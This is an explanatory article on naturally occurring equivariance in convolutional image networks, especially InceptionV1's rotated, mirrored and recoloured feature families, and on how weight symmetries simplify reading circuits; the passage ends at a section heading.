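# Naturally occurring equivariance in convolutional networks, and the case for and against building symmetries in

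## Equivariance, convolution and circuits

A convolutional neural network is a program, most often used on images, that passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, units that take a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before and usually replace a negative result with zero. The weights start out random, and training on labelled photographs adjusts them until the network's output identifies the right object most of the time. When researchers looked at what single neurons in such networks respond to, they kept finding neurons that detect different versions of the same feature, though nobody had designed them to: an edge that is bright on the right, the same edge after a quarter-turn, the same edge in other colours. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described this pattern in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, used it to simplify their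 analysis of one network, and took it as a sign that building such symmetries in from the start may be promising. One could also conclude the opposite, since a network that learns the symmetries by itself may not need them built in.

### Groups, equivariance and invariance

A group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo without leaving the set. For example, the quarter-turns of a square form a group. A turn of 90° followed by one of 180° makes a turn of 270°, and a further turn of 90° undoes that. The set also includes the turn of 0°, which does nothing. With mirror flips added, the group has eight members, which *Symmetries, neural nets and applications*, an online introduction to the subject, lists. Shifts of an image by whole pixels form another group, and so do all combinations of shifts and quarter-turns.

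A function f is equivariant to a group if, for every transformation g in it and every input x,

f(g·x) = g·f(x).

A function f is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x), meaning that transforming the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming the output. The two g's can act differently. For example, the g on the left may rotate an image while the g on the right transforms a list of neuron activations. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) requires only that the operations on each side combine in the same way as the transformations themselves. If the operation on the right does nothing, the formula becomes f(g·x) = f(x) and f is invariant, which is a special case of equivariance.

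A classifier as a whole should be invariant to shifts, because a cat further to the left is still a cat. The layers in between need something weaker. Cohen and Welling point out that invariant features make it impossible to check whether the parts of an object stand in the right arrangement: a layer that registered two eyes and a snout regardless of place and angle could not tell a face from a heap of parts. (Equivariance on its own is no mark of quality, though. A function that returns 1 for every input is equivariant to everything.)

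For a set of neurons, the operation on the output can be a simple permutation. InceptionV1, the network that Olah and colleagues studied, has ten neurons that each respond to curves at a different angle, and when the image rotates, each neuron's activation moves to its neighbour. The same happens with four filters small enough to work out by hand.

### Four edge filters

A filter is a small grid of weights. To get its response, one lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it and adds up the products. Take an edge filter R, which responds to patches that are bright on the right and dark on the left, and turn it counterclockwise three times:

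```
     R              U              L              D
 -1  0  1       1  1  1       1  0 -1      -1 -1 -1
 -1  0  1       0  0  0       1  0 -1       0  0  0
 -1  0  1      -1 -1 -1       1  0 -1       1  1  1
```

Now take a patch of nine pixels, with 1 for bright and 0 for dark, and turn it counterclockwise once:

```
  patch        turned patch
 0  1  1         1  1  1
 0  1  1         1  1  0
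 0  0  1         0  0  0
```

On the original patch, R gives the right column minus the left column, 3 − 0 = 3, and U gives the top row minus the bottom row, 2 − 1 = 1. L and D are the negatives of R and U. The same calculations on the turned patch give the rest of the table.

| | R | U | L | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patch | 3 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| turned patch | −1 | 3 | 1 | −3 |

The second row is the first row shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front. This holds for any patch, because a response is a sum of nine products, and turning the filter and the patch together changes only the order of the products. U on the turned patch must therefore give the same response as R on the original. The shift remains after replacing negative numbers with zero, when the first row is 3, 1, 0, 0 and the second is 0, 3, 1, 0.

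The four filters together are equivariant to the turn, but R alone is not, because its response went from 3 to −1 and no one could predict the −1 from the 3. In a real network, each filter slides over the whole image and produces a map with one response for every position. When the image turns, each map turns with it and also moves to the next filter's slot. Cohen and Welling derive this in general form and conclude that if an ordinary network happens to learn rotated copies of a filter, the stack of maps is equivariant although the individual maps are not.

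The example is exact because a quarter-turn maps the pixel grid onto itself. A turn of 36°, the step between ten evenly spaced curve neurons, does not, so we can expect only an approximate match. Olah and colleagues also found families in trained networks where one of the expected copies is missing.

### Convolution as weight tying

Ordinary convolution builds in one group, the shifts. *Symmetries, neural nets and applications* shows how with an image of only four pixels in a row, where a pixel that leaves on the right comes back in on the left. A layer that connects four pixels to four neurons in every possible way has sixteen weights. Suppose that shifting the image and then applying the layer must always give the same result as applying the layer and then shifting. Working through this condition leaves only weight matrices of the following kind (each row holds the weights into one neuron):

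```
 w1  w2  w3  w4
 w4  w1  w2  w3
 w3  w4  w1  w2
 w2  w3  w4  w1
```

Every row is the row above it moved one step along, and of sixteen free weights four remain. This is a convolution, the same little set of weights applied at every position. Forcing several connections to share one weight in this way is called weight tying. (Convolutional networks normally also restrict a filter to a few neighbouring pixels, which sets most of the matrix to zero. That is a separate choice and has nothing to do with symmetry.)

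The first layer of InceptionV1 computes each of its filters at 112 × 112 positions, so 12,544 neurons share one set of weights. Without this sharing, a network has to learn each copy separately. Olah and colleagues note that the first layer of a fully connected network trained on a visual task learns the same edge filters repeatedly at different positions.

Convolution is equivariant to shifts, but Cohen and Welling show by direct calculation that it is not equivariant to rotations. Even shift equivariance is slightly imperfect in practice. Patterns fall off the edge of the image, layers that skip positions to save computation respond a little differently when the image moves by a single pixel, and many networks end in a fully connected layer with no weight tying.

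Now let the four rows and columns of the matrix stand for four orientations instead of four pixel positions. The same matrix then describes the connections between one layer's four edge neurons and four similar neurons in the next. The weight w1 connects neurons of the same orientation, w3 connects neurons of opposite orientation, and w2 and w4 connect neurons a quarter-turn apart in one direction or the other. (In a convolutional layer each of these entries is itself a small grid of weights, and the grid turns along with the neurons.) What matters is the relation between two neurons, never which particular two they are. The general rule reads

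W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b)),

where a is a neuron in one layer, b a neuron in the next, and T a transformation that carries each neuron to its transformed counterpart. One can see why the rule must hold. If the image changes by T, the activity of a moves to T(a), and for the layer to be equivariant the effect on b has to move to T(b). So T(a) must influence T(b) exactly as much as a influenced b.

Ravanbakhsh, Schneider and Póczos (2017), in *Equivariance Through Parameter-Sharing*, turned this into a theorem about finite groups that act by rearranging neurons. In the theorem, connections in a layer have the same colour if their weights are tied. If different colours carry different weights and the function applied after the weighted sum is strictly monotonic, the layer is equivariant to exactly those rearrangements of its neurons that leave the colouring unchanged. A designer can therefore choose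 a symmetry and work out which weights to tie. *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026) gives the rule as one free parameter for each orbit of weights, where an orbit is a set of weights that the transformations carry into one another.

A network can come to follow the rule in two ways. Its designer can enforce the rule, as ordinary convolution does for shifts and group convolution does for larger groups, so that the symmetry holds whatever the training data. In natural equivariance, the design leaves the relevant weights free, but they move towards the rule during training. Olah and colleagues report that the weights of InceptionV1 follow the rule at least approximately for rotation and some other transformations, although only shifts were built in.

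Designers can also leave the architecture unchanged and use data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the examples. To teach a network quarter-turns, they add each photograph in its three other orientations with the same label. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call augmentation the simplest method of achieving equivariance. With a group of n transformations, it multiplies the training data, and therefore the training compute, by up to n, but the finished network takes no more compute to run. It gives no guarantee about images unlike those in training. In a classification task, the unchanged labels require only that the final answer be invariant, and don't specify how the intermediate layers should respond to the transformations.

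### InceptionV1 and its circuits

Most of the neuron-by-neuron evidence on natural equivariance comes from one network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* and built it for that year's ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. It has 22 layers with weights. Around a hundred of the classes are dog breeds, some as similar as the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog, which explains why so many of the network's neurons respond to snouts and fur. InceptionV1 is small and old by present standards, but researchers know its insides unusually well and still use it as a test case. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) tested a new analysis method on it for that reason.

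The five early layers matter most for what follows. Three of them, conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2, are plain convolutions. The other two, mixed3a and mixed3b, run filters of several sizes side by side and join the results. The five layers have 64, 64, 192, 256 and 480 filters, 1,056 in all, and the literature counts each filter as one neuron, however many positions it covers. The filters detect edges and colour contrasts at first, then curves, small circles and object boundaries in later layers.

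To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers collect photographs that activate it and use feature visualisation. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a procedure that starts from an image of random noise, computes how each pixel would have to change to make the neuron fire more, changes the pixels slightly, and repeats. Since the procedure adds only what raises the activation, it helps to separate what drives a neuron from what merely tends to appear in the same photographs. However, without some constraint that keeps the image natural, the result is mostly high-frequency noise, and a single image may show only part of what the neuron responds to. One neuron in the layer after mixed3b seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads, until further visualisations and real photographs showed that it responds to fur texture in general, and to a spoon with a similar surface.

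In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that a neuron responds to or, more generally, a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. A feature family is a set of features that are transformed copies of one template. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a group of features together with the weights that connect them, which can be read as a piece of computation. A positive weight means that the earlier feature excites the later one, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. In a 5 × 5 convolution, two neurons are connected by a grid of 25 such weights, which shows where in the window the earlier feature excites or inhibits the later one. Claims about a circuit are falsifiable, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

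Reading circuits this way works only as long as neurons have one meaning each, and many do not. One neuron in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, to the fronts of cars and to cat legs. If two neurons with five meanings each are connected, a single weight stands for 25 relations at once. Olah and colleagues attribute this to superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has neurons, which works tolerably well when the features seldom occur together. Such mixed neurons become more common with depth in InceptionV1, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes, so the early layers are the easier ones to read. The usual remedy today is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

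x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a feature's direction, fᵢ(x) is how strongly the feature is present, and b is a constant. A penalty during training keeps most of the fᵢ(x) at zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that researchers had applied the method to language models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied it to the five early layers, using dictionaries two to eight times the size of the activations. This recovered interpretable features that nobody had been able to see in single neurons.

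## Rotated, mirrored and recoloured copies of features in trained networks

A first-layer filter connects directly to the pixels, so one can view its weights as a small picture. In networks trained on photographs, many of these pictures show Gabor filters, which consist of a few parallel light and dark stripes that fade out towards the border of the patch. Each Gabor filter responds to an edge at one position, angle and width. Learning methods tend to produce many of them that differ mainly in position, angle or size.

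### The same edge filter many times over

Bergstra, Courville and Bengio (2011), in *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images*, tried to find out how much of such a collection is repetition. Sparse coding rebuilds an image as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, much as a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations. When the images are photographs, the vast majority of the entries become edge detectors. Bergstra and colleagues kept the weighted sum but allowed the dictionary only one learned filter, u. Every entry had the form

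w = translate(rotate(scale(u)))

with its own randomly drawn angle, two shifts and two stretches, and training could change nothing but u. (The paper's subtitle is "One Gabor to Rule them All".)

After training on 5,000 photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, u had become a Gabor filter. An ordinary dictionary of the same size needed about twice as many non-zero coefficients to rebuild new photographs with the same error. A hundred images were more than enough to learn u, since every edge, whatever its position and angle, helps to train the same filter. An ordinary dictionary has to learn each copy from its own examples, and with 5,000 images the larger dictionaries ended up storing whole training images. Five thousand images is very little data for a dictionary of 4,000 entries, and more would presumably have narrowed the gap, but transformed copies of one filter still replaced hundreds of separately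 learned filters.

Sparse coding uses no labels, and it is less clear whether a fully connected network trained to classify images also learns shifted copies of one filter. Olah and colleagues say in passing that it does. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) write in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* that such networks do not develop local, repeated filters on ordinary image classification unless training includes something extra, such as weight pruning or a specially designed penalty.

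Ingrosso and Goldt did find artificial data on which the copies appear. Their images were random blotchy patterns of 28 × 28 pixels in two classes, one with a coarser pattern than the other, and a network with 100 hidden neurons had to tell the classes apart. No position in the images was special, and a single setting controlled how sharp the edges of the blotches were. With sharp edges, the network classified over 98% of the images correctly, and about half of its neurons ended up with weights concentrated in one small region. (The weights of the other half became wavy patterns that covered the whole image.) The measure of concentration was the inverse participation ratio,

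IPR(w) = Σᵢ wᵢ⁴ / (Σᵢ wᵢ²)²

which is 1 if a single pixel carries all the weight and 1/784 if all 784 pixels carry the same weight. In a one-dimensional version of the task with more neurons, the local filters were spread over the whole input, and they closely resembled the filters that a convolutional network learned from the same task.

As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt replaced the images with Gaussian noise that had the same correlations between pairs of pixels. The new images looked blurry but still had no special position. The network classified them almost as well, but no local filters formed. So a network can train on data that are perfectly symmetric under shifts and still not learn shifted copies of a filter. In this experiment, the copies formed only when the images also had sharp edges, which show up only in correlations among more than two pixels. Photographs have sharp edges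 too, so something else must be missing in ordinary image classification. One candidate is the amount of data, because estimating these higher correlations takes a large sample.

Convolution supplies shifted copies of each feature by design, but a network must learn any rotated, mirrored or recoloured copies. Olah and colleagues point out that many filters in the first layer of a well-trained convolutional network are alike except for rotation, scale and hue. They show this on a version of InceptionV1 from the software library TF-Slim, because the original network's filters are messier. They suspect the difference comes from batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training and is absent from the original.

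### The families in InceptionV1

Researchers had often remarked on the repetition in the first layer, where it is easy to see. In December 2020, Olah and colleagues presented a collection of feature families from the layers above it. The main kinds are these:

| The copies differ in | Examples | Where they are common in InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| rotation | detectors of curves, lines, edges and changes of texture | early layers |
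| scale | circle detectors | small ones in early layers, large ones in later layers |
| hue | detectors of a coloured centre with the opposite hue around it | up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| hue and rotation together | detectors of one hue next to its opposite | early layers |
| left-right mirroring | dog snouts, S-curves, a person beside an animal | middle layers |

How far a feature has to turn before it looks the same again depends on its shape. A curve has to turn 360°, a line 180°, and a hatched texture 90°. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, later confirmed the difference between curves and lines in mixed3b with an automatic method. Shape also determines whether mirroring produces a new feature. The mirror image of a simple curve is the same curve at another angle, so a full set of rotated curve detectors already contains all the mirrored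 ones. No rotation turns an S into its mirror image, however, so an S-curve detector and its mirror image are different features.

Unlike rotated copies, copies of a feature at different scales are usually in different layers. Neurons in later layers respond to larger parts of the image, so mixed3a contains a detector for small circles, while a detector for large ones appears only after mixed3b. Enlarging the image moves the activity to another layer instead of to another neuron in the same layer. The equation f(g·x) = g·f(x), with f as a single layer, does not describe this, although the features resemble each other as clearly as rotated copies do.

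The combination of hue and rotation has a twist. Take a detector for red on the left and cyan on the right, where cyan is the hue opposite to red on the colour wheel. Moving both hues by 180° around the wheel gives cyan on the left and red on the right. Turning the original detector by 180° gives exactly the same thing. In the notation of Olah and colleagues,

(hue + 180°, orientation) = (hue, orientation + 180°).

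Eight hues and eight orientations therefore give 64 combinations but only 32 different detectors. In a grid where orientation runs through the full 360° and hue through only 180°, the bottom row continues at the top, shifted by half a turn. A designer who overlooked this shift and gave a network separate copies for every hue and every angle would build each detector twice.

In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and mirrored pairs become quite common, probably because dogs in photographs face left about as often as right but are seldom upside down.

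Other families of features are related more loosely. InceptionV1 has versions of the same dog-head detector for short and long snouts, and versions of the same feature for humans and dogs. In a network trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, Olah and colleagues found units that differ in camera perspective. They acknowledge that this wouldn't usually be called equivariance, but consider it essentially the same thing. It doesn't meet the formal definition, at least until somebody specifies an operation g that lengthens the snout in any photograph of a dog. Snout lengths also don't form a group in any obvious way, since repeated lengthening doesn't return a snout to its starting point, as repeated rotation can, and there is a limit to how long a snout can be.

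Olah and colleagues write that the vast majority of features in the early layers seem to be equivariant to rotation, hue, scale or some combination of these. This is their impression from looking at a very large number of neurons, and they give no figure.

### Testing the curve detectors

Two neurons can respond differently to real images even if their feature visualisations look like rotated copies of each other. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (*Curve Detectors*, 2020) therefore spent months studying the ten curve neurons of mixed3b. They chose curves partly because artificial ones are easy to draw, and partly because other researchers doubted that neurons detect anything meaningful.

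Most of the detailed work concerned a single neuron, number 379. It fires in 11% of cases across the dataset, mostly weakly. One author sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. His four categories were a curve in the neuron's preferred orientation, an imperfect curve, no curve, and a curve more than 45° away from the preferred orientation. The labels agreed well with the activations at both ends of the scale. The images that activated the neuron most strongly showed curves in the preferred orientation, and those with the most negative values (before the network sets negative values to zero) showed curves in other orientations.

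The results are less clear between these extremes. Weak activations vastly outnumber strong ones, and the labeller saw no curve in many of the weakly activating images. When each image is weighted by how strongly the neuron fires, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. They have some evidence for this: visualising what had excited the neuron revealed faint curves in many of the images labelled as having none. A sceptic could still say that the labels leave nearly half of the neuron's output unexplained.

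To test the rotation, they took photographs that activate one of the curve neurons, turned them, and recorded the response of the whole family at every angle. This gives a tuning curve, a standard tool of neuroscience that plots a neuron's response against one property of the stimulus. Each neuron's curve has a bell-shaped bump around its preferred angle, and as one neuron stops firing, its neighbour starts. The four hand-made edge filters showed this pattern exactly, but here the network learned its filters in training.

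Rotating a photograph changes the angle of a curve but not its radius or colour, so Cammarata and colleagues drew their own curves to vary all three. Simple drawings activated the curve neurons by up to 24 standard deviations above the average on the dataset. Each neuron responded most to drawings that matched the orientation and curvature of its feature visualisation, while fill and colour made little difference. The neurons also respond somewhat to straight edges and to angles, but they don't seem to detect orientation alone, because their response grew with every step in a series of drawings that gradually turned an angle into an arc. The sequel, *Curve Circuits* (2021), adds a further check with a small network whose weights were written by hand, using ideas found in the learned network. Its curve neurons respond to the same kind of drawings much as the learned neurons do.

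The drawings also showed that barely perceptible changes in a line's orientation or curvature can move a neuron's response by several standard deviations. The bumps are smooth only in broad outline, so we should not expect one neuron's response to a drawing to match its neighbour's response to the rotated drawing very closely.

Curve neurons exist in four consecutive layers, from conv2d2 to the layer after mixed3b, and they change from layer to layer. In conv2d2 and mixed3a, each also responds weakly to curves turned by 180° from its preferred angle, a response that Cammarata and colleagues call an echo. The echoes are gone in mixed3b. In the next layer, the curve neurons are better described as object detectors. The preferred angles of one were confusing until example photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant.

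### High-low frequency detectors

Curve detectors were easy to look for because neuroscientists had already found them in animal brains. Researchers who expect to find a family of features may see one where there are only loose resemblances, so a second well-tested family is useful evidence because it surprised the people who found it. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond where a finely detailed area borders a smooth one. A typical example is a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background, but the neurons also respond to watermark text, so they do more than find the outlines of objects.

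The test resembled the one for curves. Schubert and colleagues drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, and varied both the angle of the border and the difference between the patterns. Each neuron preferred a limited range of angles, and together they covered all 360°. A half-turn matters for these neurons because it swaps the fine and coarse sides. The weights are consistent with this, since all fifteen neurons combine the same two components in different spatial arrangements.

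Schubert and colleagues also found the same neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, three other image classifiers with quite different architectures. The preferred angles vary a little, but each network has its own family that covers the full circle. The neurons also sit at similar depths, between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. All of them are single neurons, so the match does not depend on how neurons are combined. The evidence is weaker for a version of AlexNet trained on scenes instead of objects, where they list three candidates, for the directions down-up, left-right and up-down, but none for right-left.

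### Missing copies and hand-picked examples

Missing partners are common enough that Olah and colleagues mention them as a general limitation. Even the ten curve neurons of mixed3b, the best-studied family, are unevenly spaced. Their tuning curves leave two large gaps on one side of the circle and smaller ones on the opposite side. Some other neurons, which respond to curves at two different angles, help fill these gaps, and Gorton later used sparse autoencoders to find curve features in the gaps. For single neurons alone, the equation for equivariance fails there, because as a curve rotates into a gap, the activity of one neuron fades and no neighbour becomes active in its place.

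Members of a family may also differ in ways that a tuning curve doesn't show. One may have slightly different connections, or an exception that the others lack, and Olah and colleagues warn that someone who treats them all as copies of one template could miss this.

They also found the families by going through neurons one at a time, and one of them picked the examples for publication. This is enough to show that such families exist, but we can't use it to determine what proportion of neurons belongs to one, or how many apparent families a different observer would have rejected.

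The evidence also relies on InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues report at least some equivariance in every model they studied that was trained on natural images, and Cammarata and colleagues say that every vision model they explored in detail has neurons that detect curves. These statements carry some weight because the two groups, which overlap, had examined many neurons. But "at least some" is a weak claim, and little supporting detail has been published except on the high-low frequency detectors.

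Researchers no longer favour the single neuron as the unit of analysis because of superposition, as Gorton notes in the paper on group crosscoders. When a copy of a feature has no neuron of its own, the network may never have learned it, or may store it in a combination of neurons that nobody thought to look at. The second explanation turned out to be correct for at least some of the missing curves.

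### Repeated filters in newer networks

Many later convolutional networks split each convolution into two steps, which makes their filters easy to inspect at any depth. The depthwise step slides a separate filter over each channel, which is the map of one neuron's responses across the image. The pointwise step then mixes the channels at each position, without using neighbouring positions. The purpose of the split is to reduce the number of weights. With 96 channels and 7 × 7 filters, an ordinary convolution has 7² × 96² = 451,584 weights, while the two steps together have 7² × 96 + 96² = 13,920. As a side effect, each depthwise filter is a single small grid that can be printed as a picture, like a filter in the first layer.

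Many of the learned filters look alike. *Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization* (2022) reports that in MobileNets, ShuffleNetV2, EfficientNets and similar designs, the depthwise filters in layers that reduce the resolution usually look like Gaussian blurs, smooth blobs that average a pixel with its surroundings. Filters that resemble the standard edge detectors of image processing also recur. The paper also defines a set of eight filters, six for edges and two for blurring, that stay fixed during training.

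In a larger survey that used a different method, Babaiee and coworkers clustered millions of trained depthwise filters, focusing on ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional design that competes with transformers. The filters fell into a few classes, which resembled Gaussian blurs and their derivatives (a derivative of a blur is a smooth edge filter). The same classes appeared across layer depths, architectures and training datasets. A search then reduced the filters to eight "master key filters", the same number as above, without a major loss of performance.

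Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, fitted a simple formula to each of the eight filters. One is a blob, one sharpens the image, and two are edge filters, one horizontal and one vertical. The remaining four are very small edge filters that sit slightly off centre. When Lindeberg and colleagues put the eight idealised filters into a reduced version of ConvNeXt, its accuracy on ImageNet was almost as good as with filters trained from scratch. This result would be hard to get if the thousands of learned filters differed in ways that mattered.

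At first sight, a horizontal and a vertical edge filter make a rather poor family next to ten curve detectors. But a network with a pointwise step has little use for more. For a blur that is equally wide in all directions, the edge filter at any angle θ is a weighted sum of the two,

D(θ) = cos θ · D(horizontal) + sin θ · D(vertical),

and a weighted sum of channels is just what the pointwise step computes. If two channels carry the same content and the depthwise step applies one filter to each, the pointwise step can produce an edge detector at whatever angle it needs. It can also reverse a filter's sign with a negative weight, so that an edge filter for bright on the left comes free with the one for bright on the right. Any larger families of rotated features in these networks would therefore lie in the mixed channels. The clustering did not examine those, and it shows that the same few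 filters recur throughout the network without showing that its features turn together when the image does.

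## How symmetry shortens the reading of a circuit

Rotated copies of a feature make a circuit easier to read only if the weights that compute them are rotated copies too. Two neurons can respond to rotated versions of the same shape and still have quite different weights. Olah and colleagues think the symmetry among InceptionV1's neurons reflects a deeper, approximate symmetry in the weights.

If K(a→b) is the kernel, or grid of weights, that connects neuron a to neuron b in a convolutional layer, and T is a rotation, the earlier rule for symmetric weights becomes

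K(T(a)→T(b)) = T·K(a→b).

If two connected neurons are each replaced by their rotated versions, the kernel between them is a rotated copy of the original. The number of kernels a reader can skip depends on which of the two neurons respond differently when the image is rotated.

### Invariant to equivariant: textures into borders

If a is invariant, T(a) = a, so the rule becomes K(a→T(b)) = T·K(a→b). Rotating one kernel step by step then gives the connections from a to every member of b's family.

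The high-low frequency detectors of mixed3a, which respond where a finely detailed area borders a smooth one, work this way. Their sensitivity to direction could come from earlier neurons that already had it, or it could arise at this step from neurons that didn't. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert and colleagues examined the weights to find out which. Most of the strong inputs to one detector, number 110, fell into two groups. Neurons in one group excite it from the left and inhibit it from the right, and neurons in the other do the reverse. All the other detectors had the same two groups of inputs, with the kernels at different angles.

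Schubert and colleagues then condensed each group into a single weighted sum of neurons, using a standard method for splitting a large table of numbers into a few recurring patterns. They tested the two sums on drawn textures. One responded to fine patterns and the other to coarse patterns, and both mostly ignored the angle of the pattern. So the inputs are close to invariant, and the direction comes from their arrangement. For a detector with the fine side on the left, the two kernels look roughly like this:

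```
 fine-texture input     coarse-texture input
     +  0  -                 -  0  +
     +  0  -                 -  0  +
     +  0  -                 -  0  +
```

Rotating both grids 90° counterclockwise gives the detector with the fine side at the bottom. Fifteen detectors and two inputs make thirty kernels, but because of the symmetry we only need to read two. The second is almost exactly the first with its signs reversed, so in practice reading one is enough.

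Symmetry accounts for only part of this saving. The layer conv2d2 has 192 neurons, so its full connection to the fifteen detectors consists of 15 × 192 = 2,880 kernels. Grouping the neurons into two sums reduces these to 30 without using symmetry. InceptionV1's design may have made the grouping easier, because it compresses the output of conv2d2 into a small number of channels before applying the filters of mixed3a. However, Schubert and colleagues found similar groups in networks without this bottleneck.

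### Equivariant to invariant: the same weights transposed

Now let b be the invariant neuron, so that K(T(a)→b) = T·K(a→b). For example, b could be a centre-surround detector that responds to a green spot on a purple background. Its inputs are colour contrast detectors, each responding to green on one side and purple on the other.

At the right-hand edge of the spot, green lies on the left and purple on the right. The contrast detector for this arrangement should therefore excite the centre-surround neuron when it fires to the right of the centre, and inhibit it when it fires to the left, where green would be outside the spot and purple inside. At the top edge, green lies below purple, so the detector for that arrangement needs the same kernel rotated by 90 degrees.

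The learned weights follow this pattern. Olah and colleagues point out that it matches the high-low circuit with inputs and outputs swapped, which transposes the table of weights. The table below uses the four edge filters from the earlier worked example, R, U, L and D, as idealised kernels.

| | right | top | left | bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from the fine-texture input to the detector with its fine side at the … | R | U | L | D |
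| from the contrast detector with purple at the … to the neuron for a green spot on purple | R | U | L | D |

The first row has one input and four outputs, and the second has four inputs and one output. We can work out the neuron for a purple spot on green without inspecting any more kernels. Swapping the two colours has the same effect on a contrast detector as rotating it by half a turn, so this neuron uses the same four kernels in the order L, D, R, U.

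InceptionV1 sometimes uses the two patterns one after the other. Neurons for colour in general and neurons for black and white first combine into detectors for a border between a coloured area and a black-and-white one, at various angles. A major use of these detectors is to form neurons for a coloured centre with a black-and-white surround, or the reverse, which have no preferred angle. The network also combines angled detectors into one with no preferred angle at different scales. Small-curve detectors combine into the small-circle detector, and two layers later large-curve detectors combine into the large-circle detector.

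A neuron can also be invariant to only some rotations. A vertical boundary is still vertical after a half-turn, but not after a quarter-turn. By this rule, a detector for vertical boundaries should treat two high-low frequency detectors alike if they are half a turn apart. Schubert and colleagues found this in neuron 345 of mixed3b. High-low detectors for a change across a vertical line excite this neuron along a vertical strip, whichever side has the finer texture.

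### Equivariant to equivariant: early curves into later curves

When both neurons are equivariant to rotation, the shape of the kernel connecting them depends on their relative angle. Rotating both neurons by the same amount only rotates the kernel.

The curve detectors of mixed3b receive most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. Olah and colleagues describe the 5 × 5 kernels connecting the simpler curve detectors to the later ones in *Zoom In*. If the two neurons prefer the same orientation, the kernel contains strong positive weights in the shape of the curve, surrounded by weights that are slightly negative or zero. The earlier neuron therefore excites the later one when it detects a small piece of curve running in the right direction at any point along the later neuron's curve. If the two prefer opposite orientations, the weights along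 the curve are negative. If their orientations differ only slightly, the weights are often more strongly positive on the side of the curve where the two agree better.

The 2020 article on equivariance shows the symmetry with four curve detectors a quarter-turn apart. Their sixteen kernels follow the matrix of w1, w2, w3 and w4 given earlier for four orientations. The kernels in the w1 positions (same orientation) excite, those in the w3 positions (opposite orientation) inhibit, and the kernels within each set are rotated versions of one another.

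These kernels slightly simplify the network. InceptionV1 computes the step in two parts, first mixing channels at each position and then applying the 5 × 5 filters. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together, which ignores that the network sets negative values to zero between the two parts.

Colour works similarly, except that the weight depends on the distance between two hues on the colour wheel instead of the angle. Between two layers of centre-surround detectors, a neuron for one hue excites the neuron for the same hue and tends to inhibit those for slightly different hues. The weights are close to zero for very different hues. Someone who knows how the weight varies with the distance between hues can fill in the whole table of weights.

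### Counting the kernels

If ten curve detectors, spaced 36° apart, feed ten more in the next layer, 10 × 10 = 100 kernels connect them. At 5 × 5 weights each, the kernels contain 2,500 weights.

Repeatedly rotating everything by 36° changes the pair (0, 3) into (1, 4), then (2, 5), and so on around to (9, 2). These ten pairs share one kernel at ten different angles. Apart from its angle, a kernel depends only on the difference between the two numbers, which can take ten values, so there are ten kernels to read.

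Mirror images reduce the number further. A mirror reverses the direction of rotation, so a later curve turned 36° clockwise from the earlier one becomes one turned 36° counterclockwise.

| Angle between the two curves | Kernels to read |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 36° either way | 1 |
| 72° either way | 1 |
| 108° either way | 1 |
| 144° either way | 1 |
| 180° | 1 |

This leaves six kernels. The two for 0° and 180° are their own mirror images, so 15 of the 25 weights in each determine the other ten. Thus 4 × 25 + 2 × 15 = 130 weights determine all 2,500.

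When a circuit has two symmetries, there are even fewer distinct kernels to read. In InceptionV1, colour contrast detectors also feed line detectors, because a line is easier to recognise when the colours on its two sides differ. A horizontal colour border excites a horizontal line detector whatever the hues are, and a vertical border inhibits it. If the 32 contrast detectors counted earlier, for eight hues and eight orientations, feed four line detectors, there are 128 kernels. Hue makes no difference, and the angle between border and line can only be 0°, 45°, 90° or 135°, so only four kernels are distinct, or three if mirror images count as one.

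All of these counts are idealised. A 36° turn fits the pixel grid poorly. The real curve detectors are also unevenly spaced, so their angles to the earlier curves don't fall into ten neat groups. A reader of the real network has to learn how the kernel changes with the angle, which is more work than reading six grids but still much less than reading a hundred. The curve detectors also have inputs other than curves. The layer before has 256 neurons, so ten curve detectors in mixed3b receive 2,560 kernels. The hundred kernels from earlier curves are about 4% of these, although they include some of the strongest.

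The count also depends on convolution reusing each kernel at every position. Olah and colleagues consider this one of the biggest and least discussed advantages they have over neuroscientists, who face tens of thousands of shifted copies of a feature that a convolutional network represents with one neuron.

### Mirrored dog heads

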